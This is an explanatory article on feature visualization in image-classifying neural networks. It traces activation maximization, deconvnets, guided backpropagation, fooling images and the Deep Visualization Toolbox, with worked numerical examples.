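# Feature visualization by optimization and the viewers built on it, from the Deep Visualization Toolbox to OpenAI Microscope

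## What it means to picture what a neuron responds to

Feature visualization is a method for studying neural networks that recognize images. A researcher picks one part of a trained network, such as a single neuron, and uses a computer to create an image that makes that part respond as strongly as possible. The image might show a curved edge, a patch of fur or something like a dog's face, and people use it to guess what the part detects. Erhan and colleagues introduced the basic procedure in 2009. Other researchers later built viewers, which are interactive programs and websites for browsing what the parts of a network respond to.

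Researchers have to guess what a neuron responds to because nobody decides in advance what it will do. Training automatically sets millions of numbers inside the network, and the people who run the training know what the whole network is for but not what any particular part contributes.

### From pixels to class scores

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a score for each category on a fixed list. The computer represents a color picture as a grid of numbers, three for every pixel (red, green and blue). The classifiers in this field are mostly convolutional networks, which turn that grid into scores through a series of layers. Each layer computes a new grid of numbers from the previous one.

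Most of the computation is done by filters, which are small blocks of numbers called weights. In an example from *Convolutional Neural Networks (CNNs / ConvNets)*, part of Stanford's CS231n course, a filter covers a patch of 5 by 5 pixels in all three colors, so it has 75 weights. The program lays the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the number underneath, adds up the products and then adds one more learned constant, the bias. The sum is large when the patch is bright where the weights are positive and dark where they are negative. Rectification then replaces any negative sum with zero. The result is an activation, which measures how strongly the filter responded at that spot. The program slides the filter across the whole image, repeating the calculation to produce a map of activations.

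A neuron is one entry in a filter's activation map, the filter's output at one position. A channel is the whole map, produced by applying the same filter at every position. A layer has many channels, and *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) represents its activations as a cube, with two axes for position in the image and the third for the channel. The word "unit" can mean either a single neuron or a whole channel.

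Filters in the second layer do the same arithmetic on the first layer's activations instead of on colors, and each later layer works on the output of the one before it. Pooling layers shrink the maps, for instance by keeping only the largest activation in each small neighborhood. A neuron deep in the network therefore depends on a much larger area of the original picture than a neuron near the start. According to CS231n, first-layer filters typically respond to edges at some angle or to blotches of color, while higher ones can respond to honeycomb or wheel-like patterns. The last layer produces one number per category, called the class score or logit, and the softmax formula converts these scores into probabilities that sum to one.

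### ImageNet and InceptionV1

Nearly all the networks covered here learned from ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs that dates from 2009. It held over 3 million images that year, compared with tens of thousands in the datasets commonly used before, according to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024). By August 2014 it had grown to 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories, according to Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). The paper describes how ImageNet's builders collected candidate photographs from search engines and paid online workers to check whether each one showed the intended object.

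A network described as "trained on ImageNet" was usually trained on a smaller set made for an annual competition, with 1,000 categories and, from 2012, 1,281,167 training images. Russakovsky and colleagues note that 120 of those categories are dog breeds, which probably explains a good share of the snouts and floppy ears that later appeared in feature visualizations.

A Google-led entry named GoogLeNet, after the early convolutional network LeNet, won the 2014 competition. In *Going deeper with convolutions*, Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) called the general design Inception, and the 2014 version is now usually known as InceptionV1. It takes an image 224 pixels on each side and has 22 layers with trainable weights. The first layer produces 64 channels of 112 by 112 neurons. Two more ordinary filtering layers follow, and then nine "Inception modules", which papers on visualization label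 mixed3a to mixed5b. Each module runs 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5 filters and a pooling path side by side, then stacks the resulting channels. The maps get coarser and more numerous through the network. Module mixed4a, in the middle, has 512 channels of 14 by 14 neurons, and mixed5b, the last, has 1,024 channels of 7 by 7. The network then averages over positions and applies a final set of weights to produce the 1,000 class scores.

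The winning entry combined the predictions of seven networks on 144 crops of each image, and its top five predictions left out the correct label for 6.67% of images. People visualize single networks, and a single InceptionV1 using one crop per image had an error rate of 10.07% on the same measure.

InceptionV1 became the standard subject for feature visualization because its neurons "seem unusually semantically meaningful", the reason *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* gives for using it. The paper had no explanation yet for why they seem so. Pictures from InceptionV1 may therefore make the method look better than pictures from a randomly chosen network would.

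### Preferred stimuli in the brain

Neuroscientists characterized neurons by the image that excites them most, called a preferred stimulus, before anyone did so for artificial networks. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found the classic example by accident in 1958, while recording from single cells in the visual cortex of cats and projecting small spots onto the retina. For about a month the cells hardly responded. Then, hours into one recording, a cell began firing rapidly as they pushed a glass slide with a black dot on it into the projector. Hubel (1981), in *Evolution of Ideas on the Primary Visual Cortex, 1955-1978*, recalled that the cell was responding to the faint, straight shadow cast by the edge of the glass, not to the dot. It fired for a dark line within one narrow range of orientations.

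Hubel and Wiesel (1962) mapped cells systematically in *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*. They defined a cell's receptive field as the region of the retina or visual field where light can influence its firing. They classed 233 of 303 cortical cells as "simple". A simple cell's receptive field divides into excitatory areas, where light raises the firing rate, and inhibitory areas, where light lowers it. For many of these cells, the best stationary stimulus was a slit of light that just filled a long excitatory strip. Tilting the slit by more than 5 to 10 degrees usually reduced the response sharply or abolished it. Light over the whole field had almost no effect because excitation and inhibition cancelled out.

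One can work out a simple cell's preferred stimulus from its map alone. This was not possible for the other 70 cells, which Hubel and Wiesel called "complex", because maps made with small spots failed to predict their responses. For one of these cells, the experimenters had to try many shapes before they found that a horizontal slit worked. Artificial networks also have some units whose preferred stimulus one can read off directly and others that require a search.

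A strong response to an image also doesn't show what in the image the neuron is responding to. Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, treat highly activating images as hypotheses about a neuron. They point out that most neurons in the visual cortex respond strongly to pictures with little in common, so one cell might fire for a centipede, a truck and a bridge. In their recordings from macaques, images that excited the same neuron but looked quite different overall often shared a small local feature, such as a curved edge.

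### Searching a collection or making an image

Researchers can find a preferred stimulus for a unit in an artificial network in two ways. They can run a large collection of real photographs through the network, record the unit's activation for each and keep those with the highest activations. These are the unit's top dataset examples, and researchers commonly show nine. They can also synthesize an image from scratch.

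Searching is simple and yields real pictures. It also lets a researcher look at photographs that excite the unit only moderately, which gives a fuller idea of its range. But Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) list several drawbacks in their survey of the field, *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*. Every unit has to be tested on a large set of images, and the most informative image may not be in the set. Photographs are also cluttered, so if a unit responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch, a researcher cannot tell from that photograph whether the bird or the branch is responsible. The top nine images may also all show one kind of input when the unit responds to several.

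*Feature Visualization* (2017), an article that did much to standardize the method, argues that synthesizing an image by optimization separates what causes a unit to respond from what merely tends to appear alongside the cause. If a unit responds to birds but not to the branches they perch on, the procedure doesn't reward drawing a branch.

Synthesis can also find images that activate a unit more strongly than any photograph in the collection. In *XDream*, Xiao and Kreiman (2020) compared the two approaches on the "goldfish" output of a network called CaffeNet. They synthesized images with an evolutionary search that needs no access to the network's weights, because they wanted a procedure that would also work on living brains. The best of 10,000 randomly chosen ImageNet photographs gave an activation of 30.67, and the best of all 1.4 million gave 40.55. An image synthesized over 10,000 trials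 reached 72.42. But that image puts the unit in a state that none of the photographs produces, so we may learn little from it about how the unit ordinarily behaves.

### The objective

Synthesis amounts to an optimization problem. Write x for the image, meaning the full list of its pixel values, and a(x) for the activation of the chosen unit when the network receives x. The image to find is

x* = argmaxₓ [ a(x) − λR(x) ]

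where "argmax" means the x that makes the bracket as large as possible. R(x) is a regularizer, a penalty that grows as the image becomes less like a natural picture, and the number λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. With λ at zero the problem is pure activation maximization, and the usual outcome is an image that resembles noise to a person and yet excites the unit strongly.

The choice of a(x) determines what the picture shows. It can be the activation of one neuron at one position, or the total over a channel, in which case the pattern may appear all over the image. It can also be a class score, for which *Feature Visualization* recommends the score from before the softmax step over the final probability. A class's probability rises when the scores of other classes fall, so an optimizer can increase it by suppressing the other 999 classes without drawing much of the one in question.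 *Feature Visualization* offers this explanation only tentatively, but reports that the pre-softmax scores gave better-looking images.

The standard way to solve the problem is gradient ascent. Starting from random noise, the program computes the gradient of the bracket, which says for every pixel value how much the total would change if that value went up slightly. It then nudges all the pixels in the direction that helps:

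x ← x + ε · ( ∂a/∂x − λ ∂R/∂x )

with a small step size ε, and repeats until the activation is high enough or a set number of steps has passed. The landscape has many peaks, so the program may stop at a local one.

Training a network uses nearly the same method, but the program keeps the images and labels fixed and changes the weights so that the scores agree better with the labels. Visualization changes the image instead and leaves the weights as they were.

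### A unit small enough to solve by hand

A unit with two inputs, weights (3, −1) and no rectification has the activation a(x) = 3x₁ − x₂. The inputs can be thought of as the two pixels of an image, where zero is average gray, positive values are brighter and negative values are darker.

The gradient is (3, −1) whatever the image, so plain gradient ascent brightens the first pixel and darkens the second forever. Some limit is necessary. Suppose the image must keep a length (or norm) of 1, so that x₁² + x₂² = 1, and the program rescales it to that length after every step. Start from the poor choice (0, 1), where the activation is −1, and use a step size of 0.5:

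| Step | Image after rescaling | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 1) | −1 |
| 1 | (0.95, 0.32) | 2.53 |
| 2 | (1.00, −0.07) | 3.07 |
| 3 | (0.97, −0.22) | 3.15 |
| 4 | (0.96, −0.28) | 3.16 |

The images approach (0.949, −0.316), which is (3, −1) divided by its length, √10, and the activation approaches √10, about 3.162. This is the maximum because the activation equals the length of the weights times the length of the image times the cosine of the angle between them. Both lengths are fixed, so the activation is largest when the image points the same way as the weights.

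A penalty can replace the fixed length. With R(x) = x₁² + x₂², the bracketed expression is largest where (3, −1) − 2λx = 0, so x* = (3, −1)/(2λ). This optimum is also proportional to the weights, and λ affects only the contrast.

If a unit computes a weighted sum of the pixels, optimization is unnecessary because the weights, viewed as an image, already show what it responds to. Such a unit is the artificial counterpart of a simple cell, with positive weights as the excitatory area and negative weights as the inhibitory one. First-layer filters come close to this case. Deeper in the network, no single set of weights connects the pixels to the unit, because each layer applies rectification and pooling, and the gradient changes from one image to the next. The program then has to increase the unit's activation step by step, and the resulting image can depend on the starting image.

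### How attribution differs

Another family of methods, attribution, starts from a given image and estimates which parts of it were responsible for the network's response. The most familiar result is a saliency map, a heatmap laid over the image to mark the pixels that contributed most to the classification. Older papers sometimes called this "feature visualization" as well, so the two are easy to confuse.

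For the image (1, 2), the two-pixel unit's activation is 3 − 2 = 1. A simple attribution method multiplies each input by the rate at which it affects the output, which credits the first pixel with +3 and the second with −2. For the image (2, 0), the credits would be +6 and 0. Feature visualization, by contrast, takes no input image, and for this unit it always produces a multiple of (3, −1).

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* applies attribution and feature visualization together to a photograph of a Labrador retriever. Attribution can show that a channel in the middle of InceptionV1 pushed the network toward the "Labrador retriever" label, but it identifies the channel only by an index number. Feature visualization adds an image that lets a person recognize the channel as a detector of floppy ears.

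## The first pictures: gradient ascent and deconvnets, 2009 to 2014

Researchers first used optimization to visualize units in networks trained on handwritten digits and small patches of photographs. These networks were much smaller than InceptionV1. At the time, researchers usually visualized only a network's first layer, whose weights can be viewed directly as images. *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) introduced activation maximization, a method meant to show what a unit in any layer computes.

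### Gradient ascent on digits and small patches

The team studied two kinds of network, each with three layers of units. A deep belief net models how probable different images are, so it can generate new ones. A stacked denoising autoencoder learns one layer at a time, with each layer trained to restore its original input from a randomly corrupted copy. Neither network was convolutional, and neither had learned from labels when the team made the pictures. The two training sets were 2.5 million digits of 28 by 28 pixels and 100,000 patches of photographs of 12 by 12 pixels.

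For each unit they looked for

x* = argmaxₓ a(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

where ‖x‖ is the image's length and ρ is the average length of the images in the training set. The program ran gradient ascent from random pixels, rescaling the image after every step as in the two-pixel example above. It stopped when the activation was barely rising. Individual pixels could take values that no real image contains. The team tried forbidding this for the digits, but the pictures got worse.

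They ran the search from nine random starts per unit. Most starts led to roughly the same picture, which surprised them because a third-layer unit's activation could easily have many separate peaks. When they fed the finished pictures back into the network and recorded how all the units responded, each picture mostly excited its own unit. This is some evidence that the pictures weren't just patterns that excite every unit.

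Some of the third-layer pictures from the digit networks looked like pseudo-digits. In the networks trained on photographs, units in the second layer of the deep belief net responded most strongly to gratings, and some in the second and third layers of the autoencoder responded most strongly to corners. Erhan and colleagues noted that the deep belief net's first-layer filters looked poor, so anyone who had viewed only those might have dismissed it as a bad model of natural images, even though its later layers were more interesting.

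They compared activation maximization with two other methods. The first generated images from the deep belief net with one unit held on, then averaged them. The average usually looked like a whole digit, whereas activation maximization gave something more like part of one. The second added up the previous layer's filters, weighted by their connections to the unit, which ignores the nonlinear steps between layers. Activation maximization gave sharper pictures than this weighted sum, but the team had no objective measure and judged by eye.

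On patches of 20 by 20 pixels, searches from different random starts no longer converged on the same picture. Erhan and colleagues suspected that the earlier searches had converged only because the images were so simple. An ImageNet classifier takes images more than ten times as wide.

### How a deconvnet works

The next pictures started from real photographs and came from a network about the size of AlexNet, the convolutional network with which Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton won the 2012 ImageNet competition by a wide margin. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) complained that nobody could explain why AlexNet worked so well, which reduced the design of better networks to trial and error. They also objected that gradient ascent needed a careful starting point and did not show the variety of inputs that excite a unit.

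Their alternative was the deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, which runs a trained network's operations in reverse. An earlier version from 2011 was a way of learning features without labels, but this one learns nothing and reuses the filters of the network under study. The procedure goes as follows:

1. Run a photograph through the network. Wherever a pooling layer keeps the largest activation in a neighborhood, record its position. These records are called switches.
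2. Choose one activation to picture and set all the others in its layer to zero.
3. Unpool: put each value back at the position that its switch recorded, with zeros around it.
4. Rectify: replace negative values with zero.
5. Apply the transposed filters, which in practice means flipping each filter vertically and horizontally. This spreads each value over the patch below it in the pattern of the filter's weights.
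6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for each layer below, skipping the unpooling where there is no pooling layer, until the result is an image.

A small example shows what the switches do. A row of five pixels has the values (0, 3, 1, 0, 2), and a filter with weights (1, −1) responds where a pixel is brighter than its neighbor to the right. The filter's sums at the four positions are −3, 2, 1 and −2, which rectification turns into 0, 2, 1 and 0. Pooling in pairs keeps the 2 from the second position and the 1 from the third, and the switches record those positions. To visualize the 2, the program discards the 1, returns the 2 to the second position and multiplies it by the filter. The result is (0, 2, −2, 0, 0), a bright pixel next to a dark one.

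If the same network is run on (3, 0, 0, 0, 2), the largest value in the first pair is 3, at the first position, so the picture of the same pooled unit is (3, −3, 0, 0, 0). The edge has moved one pixel to the left because it was further left in the input. A deconvnet picture therefore depends on a particular photograph as well as on the unit. Zeiler and Fergus say it resembles a small piece of the original image, with its structures weighted by how much they contributed to the activation. They called their figures feature visualizations, but by the definitions in the previous section the method is closer to attribution, since it doesn't synthesize anything from scratch.

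### What the deconvnet pictures showed

Zeiler and Fergus showed nine pictures per channel instead of one. They made these from the channel's nine strongest activations across the ImageNet validation images, and showed them beside the patches of photograph that produced those activations. Their network closely resembled AlexNet, with five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, in which every unit takes input from all the units in the previous layer.

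The preferred patterns grew more complex with depth. Channels in the second layer responded to corners and combinations of edge and color. Those in the third layer responded to textures, such as mesh, and to text. Fourth-layer channels responded to dog faces and birds' legs, and fifth-layer channels responded to whole objects, including keyboards and dogs in various poses. The nine patches for one fifth-layer channel seemed to have little in common, but the deconvnet pictures highlighted the grass in the background.

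The pictures also showed how features developed during training. Features in the lower layers settled within a few passes through the training images, while those in the upper layers took 40 to 50. Early in training, a few first-layer filters grew so strong that they dominated the rest, so the pair began scaling down any filter that exceeded a fixed size.

Zeiler and Fergus's best-known use of the pictures was to redesign AlexNet. Its first layer has 11 by 11 pixel filters with a stride of 4, meaning that each filter moves four pixels at a time. They saw that these filters covered very fine and very coarse patterns but little in between. They also blamed the large stride for aliasing in the second-layer pictures, which is the appearance of false patterns when an image is sampled too sparsely. They reduced the filters to 7 by 7 and the stride to 2, which fixed both problems.

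Zeiler and Fergus's revised network was also more accurate. It left the correct label out of its top five predictions for 16.5% of validation images, compared with 18.2% for a single AlexNet and 18.1% for their own reconstruction of it. But the revised network also had a stride of 2 in the second layer and denser connections in layers three to five, where AlexNet's were sparse so that the network could be split across two graphics processors. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of these changes, so what they learned from the pictures may explain only part of the gain.

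To check that the pictures were accurate, the pair slid a gray square across a photograph and recorded the activity of the strongest fifth-layer channel at each position. The activity fell sharply when the square covered the region shown in the deconvnet picture. In a photograph of a Pomeranian, that region was the dog's face, and when the square covered the face but left a ball visible, the network classified the photograph as "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the strongest channel responded to lettering, although the classification depended most on a wheel. They showed results for three photographs. The test supports the location of the highlighted region but is too coarse to confirm the fine detail in the pictures.

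### Images of whole classes

Activation maximization reached ImageNet classifiers within weeks of the deconvnet paper. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied it to a somewhat narrower relative of AlexNet. Because their network had learned from labels, they knew which output unit stood for which category and could ask for an image of a whole class. They maximized

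S_c(x) − λ‖x‖²

where S_c is the score for class c. The program started from an image of all zeros. The network's training images had had their average subtracted, so zero stood for the average photograph, and the program added that average back at the end.

With this penalty, and ε again for the step size, each step of gradient ascent becomes

x ← (1 − 2ελ)x + ε ∂S_c/∂x

so every pixel shrinks slightly toward the average before the gradient changes it. Nguyen and colleagues point out in their survey that this amounts to a simple image prior. If pixel values followed a bell curve with variance σ² around the average, the logarithm of an image's probability would be −‖x‖²/(2σ²) plus a constant, which is the same penalty with λ = 1/(2σ²). It is a weak prior, because shuffling all the pixels of a photograph leaves the penalty unchanged. It limits extreme values but does nothing to make neighboring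 pixels agree, and high-frequency noise remained a problem for later work.

The class images combined several aspects of an object's appearance in one picture. In the survey's comparison of methods, images of "bell pepper" made with this penalty and several others show scattered pieces of pepper instead of one complete pepper. Nguyen and colleagues consider two explanations. The network may have learned only local cues, such as shiny green skin, or adding more of those cues may be easier for the optimizer than coordinating pixels across the whole image.

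Simonyan and colleagues used pre-softmax scores to keep the program from simply suppressing the other classes, as *Feature Visualization* later recommended. They tried maximizing the probability too and found the results less visually prominent, which they took as confirmation. The survey offers another explanation. If P_c is the probability of class c, its gradient is

∂P_c/∂x = P_c · ( ∂S_c/∂x − Σⱼ Pⱼ ∂Sⱼ/∂x )

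At the start of a search, P_c might be around 1 in 1,000, which makes the whole gradient tiny. Maximizing the logarithm of the probability removes the factor P_c from the gradient but still takes the other classes into account, and Nguyen had found in earlier work that this works well. The trouble with maximizing the probability itself may therefore have been slow optimization rather than the influence of the other classes. Maximizing raw scores also has a drawback, because an image that maximizes the score for "hartebeest" is likely to score highly for "impala" too, so it may not show what distinguishes the two antelopes.

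### Random directions

All of this work assumed that single units are the right things to picture. Dumitru Erhan and Rob Fergus, who were involved in it, soon helped question that assumption. A layer's activations form a list of numbers, with one entry per unit. One can look for the images that maximize a single entry, or those that maximize a weighted mixture of all the entries, called a direction. In a layer of three units, the second unit corresponds to the weights (0, 1, 0), while a random direction might be (0.6, −0.5, 0.6).

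Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, compared individual units with random directions in activation space, using AlexNet and a network trained on digits. From images the networks had not trained on, they picked those that most activated a given unit or direction. The top digits for one unit shared a round stroke at the bottom, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. AlexNet's top images also seemed to belong together, whether they came from a unit or a direction. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the meaning lies in the space of activations as a whole and not in the individual units. The same paper introduced adversarial examples, photographs with tiny changes that cause a network to misclassify them.

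If they were right, a picture of a single unit would still show something the network responds to, but the choice of that unit would be arbitrary. The evidence was thin, though. The paper displays a few rows of images and reports no ratings by people who didn't know which rows came from units, and people are good at finding a common theme in a row of pictures. The experiment used only real images, so it did not test whether synthesized pictures of random directions would look equally meaningful. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) later found evidence against this in AlexNet, where replacing the units with randomly rotated directions significantly reduced the match with human concepts.

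### Guided backpropagation

Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) found a practical weakness in deconvnets when they built a network without pooling layers and tried to visualize what it had learned, in *Striving for Simplicity*. With no pooling there are no switches, so a deconvnet can run without a photograph. This gave clear patterns for the first three layers but no sharp, recognizable structure higher up. They argued that a higher unit responds to many different inputs, so no single image can represent it and the method needs a photograph to supply structure.

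They fixed the problem by combining the deconvnet with the ordinary gradient. Simonyan and colleagues had already shown that the two differ only at the rectification step. When a program computes a gradient, it works backward from the chosen unit and passes a signal down through each layer. At a rectifier the gradient blocks the signal if the value that entered on the way up was negative. A deconvnet blocks it if the signal itself is negative. The new method, guided backpropagation, blocks it in either case:

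| Value entering the rectifier on the way up | Signal coming down | Gradient | Deconvnet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| −2 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Guided backpropagation discards negative signals, which mark things that would reduce the chosen unit's activation. It produced crisp pictures even in the highest layers, with or without switches. But the result is not the true gradient of any function, so it is hard to say what the picture means.

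### Recovering the input image

The pictures produced by the deconvnet and guided backpropagation may be mostly copies of the input photograph. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) began with a photograph of a tabby cat and VGG-16, a trained classifier with 16 layers of weights. Both methods gave clean pictures of the cat that stayed almost the same whichever class they were supposed to explain. The ordinary gradient was noisy but changed a great deal from one class score to another. Over 10,000 ImageNet photographs, the average difference between the pictures for two randomly chosen classes was much larger for the gradient than for the other two methods.

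To explain this, they analyzed a network that had learned nothing, with one layer of random filters feeding the class scores. At a patch y of the image, guided backpropagation adds up the filters w that responded to the patch (w·y > 0) and have a positive connection to the chosen score. The filters that responded point in many directions, but they all lean toward y. When there are many of them their sideways parts cancel, and the average is

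E[ w · 1(w·y > 0) ] = (c/√(2π)) · y/‖y‖

where 1(…) is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and c is the standard deviation of the random weights. The right-hand side is the patch itself with its contrast rescaled. Doing this at every position approximately rebuilds the photograph. The choice of class hardly matters, because it only determines which random half of the filters enters the sum.

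The ordinary gradient also includes filters with negative connections, which cancel the positive ones and leave noise. A deconvnet without pooling also gives noise, because it includes filters whether or not they responded to the patch. With max pooling, the switches mostly send the signal back to places where the filter did respond, because the largest value in a neighborhood is usually positive. The photograph then reappears with some texture-like flaws.

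Experiments confirmed this. In a random network with 256 filters, only guided backpropagation produced a recognizable cat at first. When Nie and colleagues added a pooling layer, the deconvnet produced one too. In an untrained VGG-16, both methods reproduced fine details of the photograph. The recovery depends on small filters, because averaging needs far fewer filters when each covers only a few pixels. A fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units produced a worse picture than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

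Training does affect the images, because trained filters respond to certain patterns and patches without those patterns drop out. Nie and colleagues call this partial image recovery. When they loaded VGG-16's trained weights one stage at a time, more of the background disappeared with each convolutional stage. Using trained rather than random weights in the fully connected layers made almost no difference.

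These tests started from class scores, while the famous deconvnet pictures show channels in convolutional layers. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Salient deconvolutional networks*, had tested both in AlexNet. They kept the switches and other records from one photograph and changed only the unit being pictured, using the most active unit, then a random one, then a random mixture of all units. The deconvnet's output barely changed, especially for class scores, so the picture depended more on the photograph than on the unit.

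Researchers disagree about how much guided backpropagation depends on the trained network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed randomizing a network's weights to see whether its explanations change. Plain gradients passed this test, but guided backpropagation failed. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) replied that this was partly due to the test images. If a photograph contains one centered object, even an untrained network may highlight it, so the maps from the trained and randomized networks agree.

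They built tasks in which the right answer depends on only part of the image. In one, each image placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. After they trained a network on such pairs, guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso. It highlighted both halves for a random network and for one without the extra training. This shows that the trained weights can matter, although the evidence is mostly example pictures. The result fits the finding that trained layers filter out parts of the photograph, and it doesn't contradict Mahendran and Vedaldi, who compared different units within one network.

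Much of what Zeiler and Fergus reported about the layers still holds. The dog faces and keyboards are visible in the photographs that most activated the corresponding channels, and finding those photographs didn't require a deconvnet. The details of a deconvnet picture are weaker evidence of what the unit detects within a patch. The claim that one channel responds to grass relies on those details, so it would need a separate test, such as covering the grass and measuring the activation. As Mahendran and Vedaldi point out, activation maximization avoids this problem because it starts from noise and has no photograph to recover.

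## The Deep Visualization Toolbox and DeepDream, 2015

Activation maximization doesn't depend on a photograph as the deconvnet does, but without constraints it usually produces images that people can't interpret. Two tools from mid-2015 dealt with this in different ways. The Deep Visualization Toolbox was a viewer that showed a network's live responses to a webcam next to images synthesized to activate its units. It used four hand-written rules to keep those images legible. DeepDream started from a photograph and exaggerated whatever a layer of the network already detected in it.

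### Fooling images

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) measured how far a network's responses can depart from what people see. They had hoped to produce a recognizable picture for each class, but instead got what they called fooling images. People see only static or abstract patterns in these images, but a network labels them with high confidence, meaning a high softmax probability for the class.

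Their main method was an evolutionary search, which needs the network's scores but not its gradients. The program stored the best image found so far for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. It picked one of the stored images, altered it at random and ran the result through a version of AlexNet. If the altered image scored higher for any class than that class's stored image, it replaced the stored image. The program then repeated the process with another image.

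The team altered images in two ways. The first changed pixels independently. The second changed a small network that computes each pixel's color from its coordinates, so one change could affect the whole picture and often produced symmetry or repetition.

With independent pixels, the median confidence across classes was 21.59% after 20,000 generations of search, although images for 45 classes reached 99% or more. The patterned images reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations. AlexNet's median confidence on real photographs it classified correctly was 86.7%, about the same as on the patterned images. Gradient ascent, starting from the average ImageNet photograph plus a little noise, raised the confidence to 99.99% for images that were also mostly unrecognizable.

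Many of the patterned images contained real cues to their labels. The "starfish" image had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" image had red stitching on white. A person who knows the label can often see why the network chose it. Many images also repeated one element, and removing some of the copies often lowered the network's confidence slightly. Nguyen and colleagues took this as a sign that networks tend to learn small and medium-sized features rather than the overall structure of objects, since real photographs rarely contain such repetition, such as many pairs of fox ears.

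They explained the fooling images by noting that a classifier learns p(y|x), the probability of a label y given an image x. Its training doesn't require it to learn p(x), the probability that an image like x would occur at all. The images it labels "starfish" can therefore include ones that look nothing like a photograph of a starfish, and an optimizer can find them.

Retraining helped with the ImageNet network but not with a network that classified handwritten digits. For the digit network, the team added the fooling images to the training set as an extra class, retrained the network, and evolved new images against it. After 15 rounds, the new images still had a median confidence above 99%. For the ImageNet network, one round cut the median from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained ImageNet network also put 45 of 70 recognizable pictures, which people had bred on a website with the same kind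 of pattern generator, into the fooling class. It had apparently learned to detect the generator's style, so the result doesn't show that it would resist other kinds of fooling image.

Other networks gave some of the images the same top label. A second ImageNet network that differed only in its random starting weights did so for about 64% of them. Between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, whose designs differ much more, the share was about a fifth.

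A high activation is therefore not enough for a useful picture of a unit. Optimization also requires a substitute for p(x), which a regularizer supplies. Nguyen and colleagues had already tried shrinking the pixel values, blurring the image and deleting its faintest pixels, which made the pictures easier to recognize but slightly lowered the network's confidence. All three researchers, Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune, also co-wrote the toolbox paper six months later, with Yosinski and Clune listed first.

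### What the toolbox showed

In *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015), Yosinski, Clune and colleagues described the toolbox and released its code. Some earlier interactive viewers existed, such as the diagnostic visualization system for machine learning pipelines presented in *ML-o-scope* (2014). The toolbox ran a network nearly identical to AlexNet, which the team had trained on ImageNet. A user could load an image file or point a webcam at a scene, then select a layer and a channel in it.

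| Panel | What it showed | When the program computed it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The webcam picture or image file | Live |
| Layer | The activation maps of all the layer's channels, as small gray images | Live |
| Selected channel | One of those maps, enlarged | Live |
| Backward pass | A gradient or deconvnet picture for the selected channel and the current input | Live |
| Synthetic images | Nine images made by regularized optimization | In advance |
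| Top dataset examples | The nine training patches that most activated the channel | In advance |
| Deconvnet pictures | One for each of those nine patches | In advance |

The fifth convolutional layer, conv5, has 256 channels of 13 by 13 neurons, and the toolbox displayed each channel as a small map in a 16 by 16 grid. A bright spot in the upper left of a map meant the channel was responding to something in the upper left of the scene. If the user moved a hand or a book across the camera's view, the bright spots moved with it.

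The last three panels needed too much computation to run live. The search through 1.3 million training images took 40 hours, according to Ecosyste.ms' *DeepVis Toolbox*, a directory entry that reproduces the program's instructions. The team supplied these panels' pictures only for its own network. Users could run other networks, including GoogLeNet, in the live panels, but had to make the remaining pictures themselves.

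### The four regularizers

To make the synthetic images, the program alternated between a step of gradient ascent and a small correction:

x ← r( x + η · ∂a/∂x )

Here η is the step size and r is an operation that makes the image slightly more regular. The formula in the first section subtracted a penalty R(x) instead. An operation is more flexible because some useful corrections, such as deleting pixels, aren't the gradient of any penalty.

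Yosinski and colleagues combined four operations:

1. L2 decay is the slight shrinking of every pixel value that Simonyan and colleagues had used for their class images.
2. Gaussian blur averages each pixel with its neighbors, giving the nearest ones the most weight. It removes fine, high-frequency patterns.
3. Clipping pixels of small norm measures how far each pixel's color is from the average image and resets the pixels with the smallest values to that average. Without it, the gradient puts some faint pattern nearly everywhere, because almost any pixel can raise the activation a little.
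4. Clipping pixels of small contribution resets those that matter least to the unit.

The program estimates each pixel's contribution by multiplying the pixel's value in each color by the corresponding gradient. It then adds the three results and ignores the sign of the sum. The earlier two-pixel attribution example used the same multiplication. Measuring the contributions exactly would require running the network once for every pixel, with that pixel set to zero.

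The two kinds of clipping can remove different pixels. Suppose one gray pixel has a value of 0.9 and a gradient of 0.01, and another has a value of 0.2 and a gradient of 2. Their contributions are about 0.009 and 0.4. Clipping by norm starts with the second pixel because it is fainter, while clipping by contribution starts with the first because it barely affects the unit.

Yosinski and colleagues used blur to counter high-frequency noise, and they tentatively explained where that noise comes from. In an experiment with four networks, the five first-layer edge filters with the coarsest patterns had an average activation of 90, compared with 5.4 for the five with the finest. For a second-layer unit to draw on both kinds equally, its weights for the fine filters must be about 17 times as large. The gradient passes back through these weights, so it pushes the pixels much harder toward fine patterns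 than toward coarse ones. The team said that this needed more study.

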